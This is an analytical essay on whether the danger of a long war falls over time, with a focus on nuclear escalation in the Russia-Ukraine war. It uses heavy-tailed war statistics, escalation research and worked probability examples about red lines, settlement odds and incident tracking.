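In the mid-20th century, the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson observed that the sizes of wars do not cluster around an average as people's heights do. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) re-examines this pattern in 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The smallest killed 1,000 people in battle, the median war killed 7,900, and the largest, the Second World War, killed 16.6 million. Such a distribution is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extremely large events are rare but much more common than they would be under a bell curve.

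The curve that best fits the larger wars in these data implies that about 30 per cent of wars with more than 7,000 battle deaths exceed 70,000, and about 9 per cent exceed 700,000. Other heavy-tailed curves fit about as well but give different probabilities for wars larger than any so far. The data therefore support preparing for a very large war, but we can't use them to estimate precisely how likely one is.

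The late political scientist Bear Braumoeller, author of *Only the Dead*, thought that the escalation process behind the two world wars was still in place. In the Mershon Center's *What's preventing next world war?*, he attributes any apparent decline in the outbreak or severity of wars to luck. His claim is about whether the world as a whole has become safer, not whether a particular war becomes safer as it goes on.

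*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compares battle deaths from one year to the next in wars between 1946 and 2008. It finds that large wars become large mainly because the fighting intensifies, not because they begin violently or last unusually long. Each additional year carried about a 10 per cent risk that deaths would roughly double, and a 1 per cent risk that they would rise tenfold or more. Over five more years, those risks compound to about 41 and 5 per cent.

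Very violent civil wars tended to become less violent the following year, but an interstate war of any size was about as likely to bring more deaths the next year as fewer. Clauset and colleagues point out that violence should fall over time if fighting mainly resolved disagreements about strength, and they suggest that commitment problems may explain why it does not.

Duration still matters to some extent. Differences in duration account for only 15 per cent of the variation in size (measured on a logarithmic scale) across all the wars in the study, but 45 per cent among wars between states. Short interstate wars were rarely very large. Prolonging a war is therefore still dangerous, even though escalation matters more than duration, because every extra year is another chance to escalate.

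The year-by-year data are also limited. They include only 22 wars between states and similar conflicts, and many entries divide a war's total deaths evenly over its years, which hides any change. None of these wars involved nuclear weapons, and a constant risk of heavier fighting does not prove that the risk of nuclear use is constant too, since nuclear weapons could be used in a year with little fighting.

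Battle deaths also don't measure catastrophic risk. One small nuclear weapon used against a remote airfield would count as nuclear use, although it might kill fewer people than a week of heavy fighting. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reserve the word "catastrophic" for events that kill at least 100 million people or are comparably bad, a threshold no recorded war has reached. Estimates of the risk from a long war can be compared only if they refer to the same kind of event.

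### Reasons to expect the danger to fall

Opponents who have fought for years know more about each other than they did in the first week. Clauset and colleagues suggest that Western governments may have prevented dramatic escalation by Russia by slowly increasing the level and sophistication of their aid to Ukraine. Each step gave Moscow time to react and the West time to see how it reacted. The Latvian site nra.lv, in *Krievijas kodolšantāža* (2026), describes Russian nuclear threats as losing their force while Western countries keep crossing Moscow's stated red lines.

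But this kind of learning can mislead. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that Russia has no red line within the next ten steps of Western support, and a 50 per cent chance that it has one, equally likely to be at any of the ten. The first step carries a 5 per cent risk. After five safe steps, the chance that there is no red line has risen to 67 per cent. But if there is one, it must be at one of the remaining five steps, so the risk of the sixth step is about 7 per cent. People can correctly become more confident that the threats are a bluff without the next step becoming safer. Staying at a level the other side has already tolerated gives a better reason to expect the hazard to fall.

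Exhaustion can also restrain both sides. An army short of soldiers, missiles and money may be unable to open a second front against NATO, even if its leaders want to. But a government with few conventional forces left might find nuclear weapons more tempting, because it already has them. Exhaustion probably lowers the risk of a wider conventional war more reliably than the risk of nuclear use.

Nuclear powers have lost wars without using their nuclear weapons, which offers some comfort about how a losing leader would act. The commentary in ZAXID.NET cites the United States in Vietnam, the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, and France, which gave up Algeria after acquiring nuclear weapons. Vietnam and Afghanistan may be weaker precedents, because they were foreign countries and Putin claims to be defending Russian land. But France had governed much of Algeria as part of its own territory. The commentary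 adds that Ukraine is not trying to inflict a total defeat on Russia, and that since 2025 it has been willing to accept a ceasefire along the current front line.

Finally, more time gives mediators more attempts. Suppose that each month a war has a 1 per cent chance of ending in a settlement and a 0.5 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and that neither changes. The chance that catastrophe comes first is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1), or 33 per cent. Tripling the monthly chance of a settlement to 3 per cent cuts this to 14 per cent. Halving the monthly chance of catastrophe instead cuts it to 20 per cent. A government can therefore reduce the danger of a long war by making each month safer and by helping to end it sooner. It should be wary of a measure that does one but undermines the other, such as threatening to attack unless the enemy accepts a deal.

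### Telling a falling hazard from a level one

The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that the danger is falling. If the risk stays at 0.5 per cent a month, the chance of 57 months without a catastrophe is about 75 per cent. If the risk starts at that level and halves each year, the chance is 89 per cent. An analyst who initially thought the two cases equally likely should now put the chance that the risk is falling at only 54 per cent.

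Dangerous incidents are more informative because there are more of them. Analysts could count missiles that land in a neighbouring state, attacks on nuclear warning sites, raised nuclear alerts and movements of warheads out of storage. They could also record how each incident ended and how long the governments took to contact each other. If ten such incidents occur each year and each has a 0.6 per cent chance of leading to nuclear use, the risk of nuclear use is about 0.5 per cent a month. That risk falls if incidents become rarer or if governments get better at handling them.

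One calm year proves little, because even if the true rate remained at ten incidents a year, about 7 per cent of years would have five or fewer by chance. Better satellites and more journalists can raise the number of incidents reported, and secrecy can lower it. Incidents can also become more serious as they become less frequent. Analysts should therefore fix their definitions in advance and apply them to the whole war.

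The hazard can jump even when good records show it has been falling. In autumn 2022, the American estimate depended on a collapse of the Russian front, so the average rate of incidents that year would have been a poor guide to the danger. A government can prepare by listing events that would cause a jump, such as a rapid advance on territory the enemy considers its own, the death of a leader, or the arrival of another great power's troops. If one of these looks likely within weeks, officials should treat the war as an urgent crisis again, even after many quiet years.
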